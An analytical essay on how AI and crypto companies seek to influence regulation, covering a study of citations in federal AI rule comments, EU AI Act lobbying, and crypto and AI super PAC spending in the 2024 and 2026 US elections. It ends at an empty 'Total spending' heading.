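Companies describe the technical advice they give officials as a public service. They know what their models can do, what a test costs and which requirements engineers couldn't meet, while most officials don't. Even some critics agree that officials lack this knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites the argument that agencies must turn to experts in the regulated industry because they lack expertise and resources of their own. It concludes that lawmakers should write few technology-specific laws and rely on general ones, such as those on fraud and negligence, because companies will shape any rules that depend on their advice.

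Part of the companies' case can be checked because one kind of advice is public. When a US federal agency wants to make a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also put out requests for information before drafting a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used these comments to compare the evidence businesses gave officials with the evidence others gave.

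The researchers collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, each of which is the file for one proposed rule or request for information. They dropped mass mailings, attached reports and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. Most of the short comments came from individuals. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked out every hyperlink, footnote and reference. The researchers checked its output against 101 documents they had labelled by hand. About four in five of the citations it returned were correct, and it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations in those documents. The researchers sorted the citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

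Longer comments contain more citations, so the main comparison holds length constant. Businesses cited about four sources in a comment of typical length.

| Who commented | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
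| Universities | 2.4 times |

The gap was widest for research. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society organisations at more than three times. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses. Companies may therefore rely on them to make legal arguments.

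Tran and colleagues tested for what the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced groups gain control of a decision by submitting more technical material than anyone else can handle. A comparison at equal length might miss this tactic, which relies on volume, but the raw counts show the same pattern. Businesses submitted the most comments (709) but cited 748 research works, fewer than civil society organisations (1,302) or universities (1,146).

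The researchers found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited themselves. They had also expected businesses to do so more than others, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56 percent cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations, and they included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses and 9 universities. Of the research that businesses cited from their own organisations, 64 percent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. This part of the study probably undercounts businesses, because they cite mostly web pages, and it is harder to identify who wrote a web page than who wrote a research article.

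Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the claim that public comments alone lead to information capture. That seems right as far as citations go, but citations are an odd measure of what companies know. A company could describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and so give officials information that no university could. The researchers also didn't look at how commenters used each source, and the business category covers any company that commented, so the averages may not describe the few that build the largest models.

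The result doesn't much support the companies' case either. If businesses are supplying technical knowledge that officials lack, they are not doing it by citing published evidence that officials could check.

### Whether comments change the rules

The study covers only what people submitted. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to any regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare with the comments. The research they review on other kinds of rules is divided. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, using more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Studies that use software to compare large numbers of comments with the final text have found weak associations at best.

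Alexander Love's 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 may explain some of the disagreement. Agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. They often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court, by showing that they considered the objections. If so, a researcher who treats a citation as a sign of influence will overestimate the influence of anyone who the agency expects will sue. Agencies did change the text in the other third of cases, although they might have made some of those changes anyway.

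Comments on a proposed rule also arrive after the agency has written a draft. A company that wants no rule, or a different kind of rule, has to reach officials earlier, usually in private. AI policy experts seem to think most of the influence lies here. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about what regulatory capture would look like in US AI policy and how companies might bring it about. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information that reaches officials. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

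Seventeen interviews can show which channels informed people worry about, but not how well any of them works, and experts who worry about capture may be more willing to discuss it. The list still helps in judging the comments study, which tested a small part of one channel. That study found no capture there, but there could be a great deal elsewhere.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI

The European Union is a partial test of whether lobbying can shape rules without election money behind it. The European Commission drafts EU laws, and its members don't run for office, so companies have no campaigns to fund. Members of the European Parliament and national ministers do need votes, but company donations play a much smaller part in their elections than in American ones. Companies still lobby heavily. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign for stricter limits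 on lobbying, added up entries in the EU's lobbying register and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year, including €10 million by Meta.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft set rules according to what an AI system was for, with the strictest reserved for high-risk uses such as hiring. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because they have many uses. By 2022 governments and members of Parliament were debating whether to treat them as high-risk too.

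In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper objecting to the treatment of general-purpose AI systems as inherently high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote of its main language model, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. *TIME* magazine obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and reported on it in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and gave them a separate, lighter set of duties. OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had asked for its views.

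The order of events suggests that OpenAI's paper may have influenced Parliament's text, and the paper itself is available, unlike the documents behind most lobbying. But OpenAI's argument was also a fairly natural reading of a law that regulates AI by its uses, and other large companies were making similar points. Nobody can tell from the documents whether Parliament would have written the same text without the paper.

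Two European developers, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, then tried to go further. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper close to what the two companies had been asking for. It opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a shareholder in the company who had been France's digital minister until 2022. The three governments also wanted Europe to have AI companies that could compete with American ones. This roughly fits what Hall and Deardorff would predict, since a company does not need to fund the campaign of a minister who already wants it to succeed.

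The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final deal, in December 2023, kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that few models reached at the time. Open-source models below that threshold are exempt from some of the duties.

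In a letter on 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, next called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused the next day. On 10 July it published a voluntary code of practice that developers could follow to show that they complied, which Meta declined to sign. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

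On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on those dates in May 2026. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. Lobbying alone does not easily explain the delay, because the same letter covered both sets of rules and only one was postponed.

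The Commission's stated reason was that Europe's standards bodies were behind schedule in writing the technical standards, which companies need in order to know how to comply with the high-risk rules. Company employees do much of that writing. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the 143 members of the committee responsible worked for companies or consultancies. Governments, universities and charities may also take part, but the work is slow and technical, and few of them can spare people able to do it.

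## Crypto industry spending in the 2024 and 2026 US elections

The crypto industry spent more than $100 million through super PACs on each of the 2024 and 2026 US elections. AI donors have copied its methods, and some of the same people run both the crypto and AI efforts. The researcher Molly White has reported that Josh Vlasto, the longtime spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake, now also heads a large AI super PAC.

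Fairshake works with two affiliates: Defend American Jobs, which backs Republicans, and Protect Progress, which backs Democrats. Its main donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) puts the industry's spending on the 2024 elections at $130 million. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) gives $200 million for Fairshake alone, but that is probably what it raised rather than spent, because it had $64 million left over. By early 2026 Fairshake had raised another $129 million, including $56 million from Coinbase, $48 million from Ripple and $24 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

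Crypto companies had a clear interest in who sat in Congress. Under President Biden, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and bonds, took an aggressive approach to them. The industry wanted Congress to pass a law giving most of the oversight of crypto to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller regulator.

### How Fairshake chose its races

Fairshake entered many races that its candidate was almost certain to win, usually with fairly small sums. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friendly lawmakers and makes the network look powerful. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, made similar choices. Of the 39 candidates it endorsed in 2024, 27 had at least a 90 percent chance of winning in forecasts, according to White. Fairshake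 also largely avoided races its candidate had little chance of winning. In Massachusetts that year, the pro-crypto Republican John Deaton challenged Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's fiercest critics, and lost by nearly 20 points with little help from the network.

Fairshake spent its largest sums on a few contests, often ones involving a critic of crypto or a seat on a committee that oversees finance. It also supported Democrats. In Michigan's 2024 Senate race it spent more than $10 million on the Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, even though the Republican, Mike Rogers, had dropped his earlier hostility to Bitcoin. Rogers complained that "the price to go from an 'F' to an 'A' is $3 million", referring to Stand With Crypto's grades for politicians. White suspects that Rogers changed position in the hope of getting crypto money. If so, Fairshake's money influenced a candidate who got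 none of it in that race, an effect that would not show up in a study of donations and votes.

Supporting both parties gave the industry allies whichever side won, but it annoyed some donors and many Republicans. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million for 2024. For 2026 they gave it nothing and put more than $21 million into a new super PAC that supports pro-Trump candidates. According to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026), Republicans were angry in May 2026 that Fairshake had not yet announced any plans to help them after they had delivered major policy wins. Their anger suggests they expected something in return, but it doesn't show that anyone had promised it.

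### Advertisements about other subjects

Fairshake's advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, and in the battleground races of 2024 they avoided it altogether, according to Fortune (2024). Coinbase had described 50 million Americans as a potential voting bloc, but *Fortune* doubted that even one "crypto voter" existed and thought the industry privately agreed. Advertising on a subject few voters care about wastes money. In the Illinois Democratic primaries of March 2026, crypto and AI super PACs instead promised to fight the Trump administration and support liberal policies, as Fortune (2026) reported.

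When Fairshake defeats a lawmaker with advertisements about other subjects, the result is a poor guide to whether voters want looser crypto rules. Federal filings do show who paid for the advertisements, so other lawmakers learn how much Fairshake can spend.

Public filings also let opponents use crypto spending against the industry's preferred candidates. Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary. The spending became a campaign issue, and Stratton won. *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that some progressive candidates in other 2026 primaries successfully attacked opponents for their crypto ties.

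### Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024

Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. According to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), the industry spent tens of millions of dollars on the race. Brown lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno, and Fairshake immediately claimed credit. Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, said "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

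That lesson is hard to draw from one race. Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points in the same election, while Brown lost by less than four. The money may have decided the race, or Moreno may have won because Trump did so well in the state.

Brown's defeat also mattered less to crypto law than its fame suggests. Republicans held 53 Senate seats after the 2024 elections. If Brown had won, they would still have held 52, and a Republican would still have chaired the Banking Committee.

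### What Congress did

Congress has voted on two kinds of crypto bill. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, covers only stablecoins. Market-structure bills would set the rules for the rest of the industry. The House passed one, FIT21, in 2024, but the Senate, then controlled by Democrats, never voted on it. Its successor, the Clarity Act, is more than 600 pages long.

| Vote | Result | Democrats in favour |
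|---|---|---|
| FIT21, House, May 2024 | 279–136 | 71 |
| GENIUS Act, Senate, June 2025 | 68–30 | 18 |
| GENIUS Act, House, July 2025 | 308–122 | 102 |
| Clarity Act, House, July 2025 | 294–134 | 78 |
| Clarity Act, Senate vote to advance, September 2026 | 49–50 | 0 |

The last vote on the Clarity Act needed 60 senators to succeed. Four Republicans joined the Democrats in voting no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One of them, Thom Tillis, supported the bill but voted against it to keep the option of a second vote, a common procedural step. The other three were worried about small banks. If crypto companies can pay rewards on stablecoins, customers may move their deposits out of community banks, which would then have less to lend.

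The Clarity Act had still not passed on 14 November 2026, when Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main Republican champions, was reported to be arguing that the bill closed a loophole Democrats had raised (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). A study by the crypto exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research judged that the Senate could advance the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 but probably wouldn't (Bulusu, 2026, *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*). If the bill hasn't passed by then, it will lapse, and Democrats will control the new Congress. Lummis predicted in May that the next opportunity might not come until 2030 (White, *Issue 107*).

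### Explaining the votes

The crypto industry's $130 million in election spending could have produced some of the votes for the GENIUS Act, but so could have each of several other changes between 2024 and 2025.

Trump's election gave the industry a president who wanted crypto laws. It also changed policy without a vote in Congress, because the new head of the SEC, Paul Atkins, had advised the industry. Trump's support mattered more for removing the risk of a veto than for winning over House Republicans, almost all of whom had voted for FIT21 before the election.

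Republican control of the Senate made a clearer difference, because the leaders who decide which bills reach the floor now wanted a crypto bill to get there. That helps explain why the Senate voted on a crypto bill in 2025 but not in 2024. The Clarity Act still failed under Republican control. Republicans needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, and more once some of their own members defected.

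Many of those Democrats had supported the industry before it defeated Brown. The two market-structure bills are the fairest comparison because they cover the same subject. House Democrats cast 71 votes for the first and 78 for the second, a small gain after the industry's most expensive campaign ever. Some of that gain may come from new members. The 102 Democratic votes for the GENIUS Act aren't good evidence of a larger shift, because that bill was narrower and we don't know how many Democrats would have voted for it in 2024.

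Fear of future spending is harder to rule out for 2025, because Brown's defeat was recent and Fairshake still had plenty of money. Even the FIT21 vote may not be a baseline free of that fear, because it came two months after Fairshake had spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic critic of the industry, in California's Senate primary. Ferguson and colleagues found a link between crypto money and Democratic votes for the GENIUS Act, but it doesn't show whether those Democrats voted out of fear or agreement.

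The Clarity Act is a better test of whether fear of the industry's spending changes how senators vote, because the threat was open and the votes can be counted. In January 2026, a day before the Senate Agriculture Committee voted on the bill, Fairshake announced that it had $193 million in cash. No Democrat on the committee voted for the bill, according to Fortune (2026). In September, despite regular threats of a repeat of Ohio, no Democratic senator voted to advance it, including Jon Ossoff, who was running for re-election in closely divided Georgia and had voted for the GENIUS Act, and Slotkin, whom Fairshake had helped to elect.

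Much of the Democrats' resistance concerned Trump. A financial disclosure published in the summer of 2026 showed that Trump had made more than $1.4 billion from crypto in a year. In July Republicans offered a rule barring presidents and members of Congress from issuing crypto tokens. It would expire when Trump left office, and the Justice Department, which Trump's appointees run, would enforce it. Angela Alsobrooks, one of two Democrats who had voted for the bill in the Banking Committee, called the proposal "an unserious offer". Alsobrooks and six other Democrats open to crypto legislation said the bill also needed stronger protections for consumers and against illicit finance.

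This suggests the president's position helped the industry in 2025 and hurt it in 2026. The industry had more money to spend in the second year but got fewer votes from many of the same senators, so fear of that money cannot have been the deciding factor in September. It may still have had smaller effects. In August, Democrats delayed the vote until after the summer recess, which let them avoid a revenge campaign for a while, according to Davis-Diver (2026) in *Crypto Democrats Are Ghosting the Industry*. The seven Democrats also kept negotiating instead of rejecting the bill outright. Fear could explain both choices, but so could a sincere wish for a better bill. The GENIUS Act had also failed its first Senate test vote, 48 to 49 in May 2025, before negotiators changed the text and enough Democrats backed it.

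### The 2026 results

Crypto super PACs spent more than $170 million of their roughly $260 million on the 2026 midterms, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026), which uses White's tracking site. Lang and Price put the industry's total at roughly $200 million. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats.

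| Race | Crypto spending | Did the industry's side win? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $64 million for Jon Husted and against Sherrod Brown | No |
| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn | Yes |
| Illinois Senate, Democratic primary | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton | No |
| Kentucky Senate, Republican primary | Nearly $8 million for Andy Barr | Yes |
| Wisconsin's 1st House district | $1.9 million for Bryan Steil and against Mitchell Berman | No |

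Brown ran again in Ohio in 2026, for the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president, and won decisively. The industry spent about $40 million supporting Husted, the Republican who held the seat, and another $24 million opposing Brown. The total was nearly five times what it spent on any other race.

About $89 million of the $170 million, or just over half, backed losing candidates or causes, according to White's breakdown. About $18 million went to candidates or causes that lost competitive primaries, $69.5 million to the losing side in competitive general elections, and $1.8 million to candidates who won their primaries and then lost in November. Most of the $89 million went to Ohio.

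Husted might have lost by more without the money. 2026 was a very good year for Democrats everywhere, just as 2024 was a good year for Republicans in Ohio. Brown's two races differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that the money worked or that it didn't. But the results do undermine Armstrong's claim about careers, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

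Fairshake said it had helped Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a member of the Banking Committee who voted for the Clarity Act, through a hard race against the independent Dan Osborn. As a Republican incumbent in a Republican state, Ricketts may not have needed the help. Osborn had spoken positively about crypto, so the network was apparently protecting a proven ally in a useful seat rather than punishing an opponent of the industry.

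The money may have had the most effect in primaries. In a district that one party always wins, the primary decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in it. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that backed winners. If the money changed some of those results, it will matter most in Democratic primaries, because Democratic members disagree about crypto. Electing one Republican instead of another rarely changes a crypto vote. White points out that Randy Fine and Jimmy Patronis, two Republicans whom the industry helped in special elections in Florida in 2025, soon voted for both crypto bills, but so did almost every other House Republican.

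### Eighty-six wins in 93 races

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that the network had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races (about 92 percent). According to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which it was the clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races.

White's counts add up to 84 wins in 92 races, one race and two wins fewer than the spokesman's. The sources don't explain the gap, which could come from races decided late or different rules about what qualifies as a race. It is too small to affect the argument, since White's figures also give an overall success rate of 91 percent.

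Fairshake's headline success rate depends almost entirely on how many safe races the network chose to enter. If its money had no effect on any voter, the 74 favourites it backed would still have won. If the 18 competitive races were coin tosses, it would have won about nine of them, for a total of 83 wins in 92 races, or 90 percent. It actually won 84. Even if it had lost every competitive race, it could still have advertised a success rate of 80 percent.

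The 10 wins in 18 competitive races are more relevant but still weak evidence of whether the spending worked. Eighteen coin tosses would produce at least 10 heads about 41 percent of the time. A coin toss is also an imperfect comparison, because Fairshake put much of its money behind struggling candidates, and a network that takes on harder races will win fewer of them even if its advertising works.

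Counting races also gives each one equal weight. The Ohio race, at $64 million, counts as one loss, and a safe seat that received a small fraction of that sum counts as one win. Fairshake could therefore win 92 percent of its races while about half of the $154.5 million it spent backed losers. To measure the money's effect, a researcher would need to compare the candidates it supported with similar candidates it didn't, for example by how far each group's results departed from forecasts made before the advertising began.

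## AI super PACs in the 2026 US midterm elections

Crypto companies mostly wanted the same thing from Congress, but AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Two networks of super PACs did most of this spending on federal races in 2026. Both copied the structure of the crypto super PAC Fairshake, with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

### The two networks

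The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million in its first year. Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir, and the AI search company Perplexity. Fairshake's Josh Vlasto runs the network with Zac Moffatt, a former adviser to the Republican Mitt Romney. Its Democratic arm is Think Big, and its Republican arm is American Mission.

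Vlasto told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" for regulating AI. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, argued that states acting individually would struggle to protect people while encouraging innovation. Vlasto denied that the group opposes state laws, noting that it supports New York's AI safety law.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors, leads the rival network. Former congressmen Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, run it. Its best-known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million early in 2026 and had given $40 million by August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The nonprofit works with three super PACs: Public First (bipartisan), Jobs and Democracy (backs Democrats) and Defending Our Values (backs Republicans).

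Public First Action wants developers of advanced AI to tell the authorities about their work ahead of time, and it wants legal protection for whistleblowers. It also opposes any federal freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". Carson accepts that national rules could override state ones if they were comprehensive. Both networks therefore say they would accept a single national law, but they disagree about how much it should require and whether states should keep legislating until Congress passes it.

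How much either network raised is unclear. Leading the Future said it had taken in $125 million by the end of 2025, but the Texas Tribune puts the total at a little over $50 million. By August 2026 press reports described Leading the Future as a $140 million network, although all the AI-focused PACs together had raised only $107 million for federal races. The larger figures probably include pledges or money held outside the super PACs.

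Public First Action says it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Carson says its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June. Voters can't tell which donors that money came from. Anthropic made its gift on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. This may not reduce the network's election spending much, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC.

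### Meta and the later entrants

Meta concentrated on the states, where lawmakers have passed most AI rules. Its super PACs planned to spend $65 million on AI-friendly state candidates in places such as California, Illinois and Texas. Meta and Google also set up California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for California legislative races. Jenkins cites an estimate by the Tech Oversight Project that more than $20 million of AI money had reached state races by August, most of it from those two companies. The totals for congressional races include none of this money.

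New groups joined during the year, including Innovation Council Action, which had about $100 million in pledges, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Two Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose Leading the Future. Guardrails Alliance wants strict safety rules and stronger workers' rights, and its backers include teachers' unions and current and former OpenAI employees. It had less than $400,000 at the end of June. Another Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans over their records on AI.

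Elon Musk, who owns an AI business, gave more than $400 million in the midterms, more than anyone else. Trackers of AI money exclude his donations because they went to general Republican causes. Including them would make the AI industry's total several times larger, but treating all his donations as an attempt to influence AI policy would be misleading.

### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who gives to them. Leading the Future's two arms, American Mission and Think Big, sent most of their money this year to newly created Delaware companies. American Mission reported spending $17.4 million through Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big spent about $21 million through Lantern Production Consultants. The money went to advertising production, airtime and consulting. *The Intercept* found the payments in federal filings, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading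 the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the findings.

The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in May that this arrangement breaks the disclosure rules, because the public can see the Delaware company but not the consultants, pollsters and advertising firms behind it. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the centre, suggested those firms may not want anyone to know they work for the network. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

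Nobody has established that the network broke the law, and the FEC can't rule on the complaint while it lacks a quorum. The arrangement makes it harder to check whether a firm working for the super PAC also works for a candidate, which is one way illegal coordination can happen. It doesn't hide the donors or which candidates the money helped.

### The New York primary

New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, is safely Democratic, so the June primary effectively chose the successor to retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future supports the law in its final form, but it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

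Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $13 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) also counts allied groups, which brings the money supporting Bores to $19 million. By that count, AI groups spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, but he came a close second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote.

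After Bores lost, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would go on supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes" of winning. Calvin thought Leading the Future had not celebrated because it knew it wasn't responsible for the defeat. Bores said the race had shown that AI was no longer a minor issue in politics.

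Calvin's account is plausible, but a rise in the polls is weak evidence for it. Little-known candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters learn who they are, particularly with $19 million of advertising behind them. The attack may have cost Bores votes, won him votes by attracting attention and allies, or done both, and the final result doesn't show which effect was larger. Lasher was also the favourite and was helped by $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

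The two networks' decisions were probably linked, too. Public First might have spent much less in Manhattan if Leading the Future had stayed away. The effect of Leading the Future's $8 million is therefore hard even to define, because without it Bores would probably have lost some of the $13 million as well.

Even if the advertisements defeated Bores, they may not have changed how the district's representative will vote on AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the same safety law and supports a pause on building data centres. On election night, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

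The networks may have cared more about how other politicians would react. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that it would target anyone who pushes for AI rules without consulting the industry, and Public First signaled that it would help such a politician. A state legislator could reasonably have drawn either lesson from the Manhattan race. On the same day in Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia won a contest for the state Senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and campaigning against AI super PAC money. Other politicians may still have been deterred.

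### The other primaries

The networks' candidates usually won in other primaries. By early July, Leading the Future had supported 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Like Fairshake's win rate, these figures are weak evidence of influence, because AI groups usually supported incumbents, who nearly always win.

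Open seats are a better place to look for an effect. In Texas, several members of Congress retired and Republicans redrew the districts, which led to crowded primaries among candidates few voters knew. American Mission spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Musk's super PAC, and paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him. Gober won the nomination for a seat that a Republican was vacating. Jessica Steinmann also won, with $511,000 in advertising from the same group. Spending on that scale could plausibly decide a low-turnout primary, but other candidates with similar backgrounds won without it.

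Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the *Texas Tribune* that the networks' strategy is "to elect kindred spirits". He added that new members may have little say in what Congress does, because that depends on which party has a majority and who sits on the important committees. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thinks the networks may also influence other lawmakers by making them afraid to anger the industry.

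The money helped less where candidates had strong opponents. Fortune reported that AI and crypto groups spent millions on Illinois's Democratic primaries in March and often lost.

### Advertisements that left out AI

The AI networks rarely advertised about AI, just as Fairshake rarely advertised about cryptocurrency. American Mission's advertisement for Gober praised a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a mention of investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Its advertisement for Steinmann promised to advance "American innovation". The Tech Oversight Project began collecting advertisements by AI super PACs in June and had more than 175 by August, most of which did not discuss AI.

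The industry's advertisements probably avoided AI because few voters cared much about it, a reason that also applied to crypto. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A weaker explanation is that the industry was hiding an unpopular position. In a March NBC News poll, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) found that Public First's advertisements also largely avoided AI, even though its position was closer to public opinion.

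By contrast, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together made AI the subject of their advertisements in October. Guardrails Alliance attacked candidates of both parties in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California, while Tomorrow Together attacked Republicans in four states.

### The general election

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and then largely withdrew. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. In July Public First had announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, but it had spent only $1.1 million on general election races. Sledge calculated that about 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, which would be roughly $3 million.

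Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated "how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may be why they held back, but another possible reason is that a network that mainly wants allies in safe seats has done most of its work once the primaries are over. The networks did not explain the change.

Leading the Future's largest general election campaign was in South Carolina. Darline Graham had taken over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July, and said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and put up a website with that name. Although the state is strongly Republican, the two were tied at 48 percent in a New York Times/Siena poll by late October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the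 midterms*). Stan puts the network's spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, found $3.2 million in federal records.

Graham lost after a group supporting Democrats ran an advertisement claiming that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". The money therefore helped her opponents make their case. But her loss doesn't show that the network's support hurt her, since she had already spoken up for data centres and the network probably stepped in because she was in trouble.

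Leading the Future entered two other competitive general elections, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and lost both. It won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district, where it supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz and Public First supported the Republican Scott Singer.

Candidates' party predicted the results better than their views on AI did. The table counts the general election candidates Gage names, except Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

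| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so one would expect this result even if the AI money had no effect. The one Republican who won was Pete Ricketts in Nebraska, whom crypto groups had also supported.

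Every candidate that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted lost, which is nominally the best record of all. Their lists total 11 names, but the Ohio senator Jon Husted is on both, so they targeted ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and several were defending seats that Democrats were already trying hard to win. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing to the Democrats. That swing could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

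### Total spending

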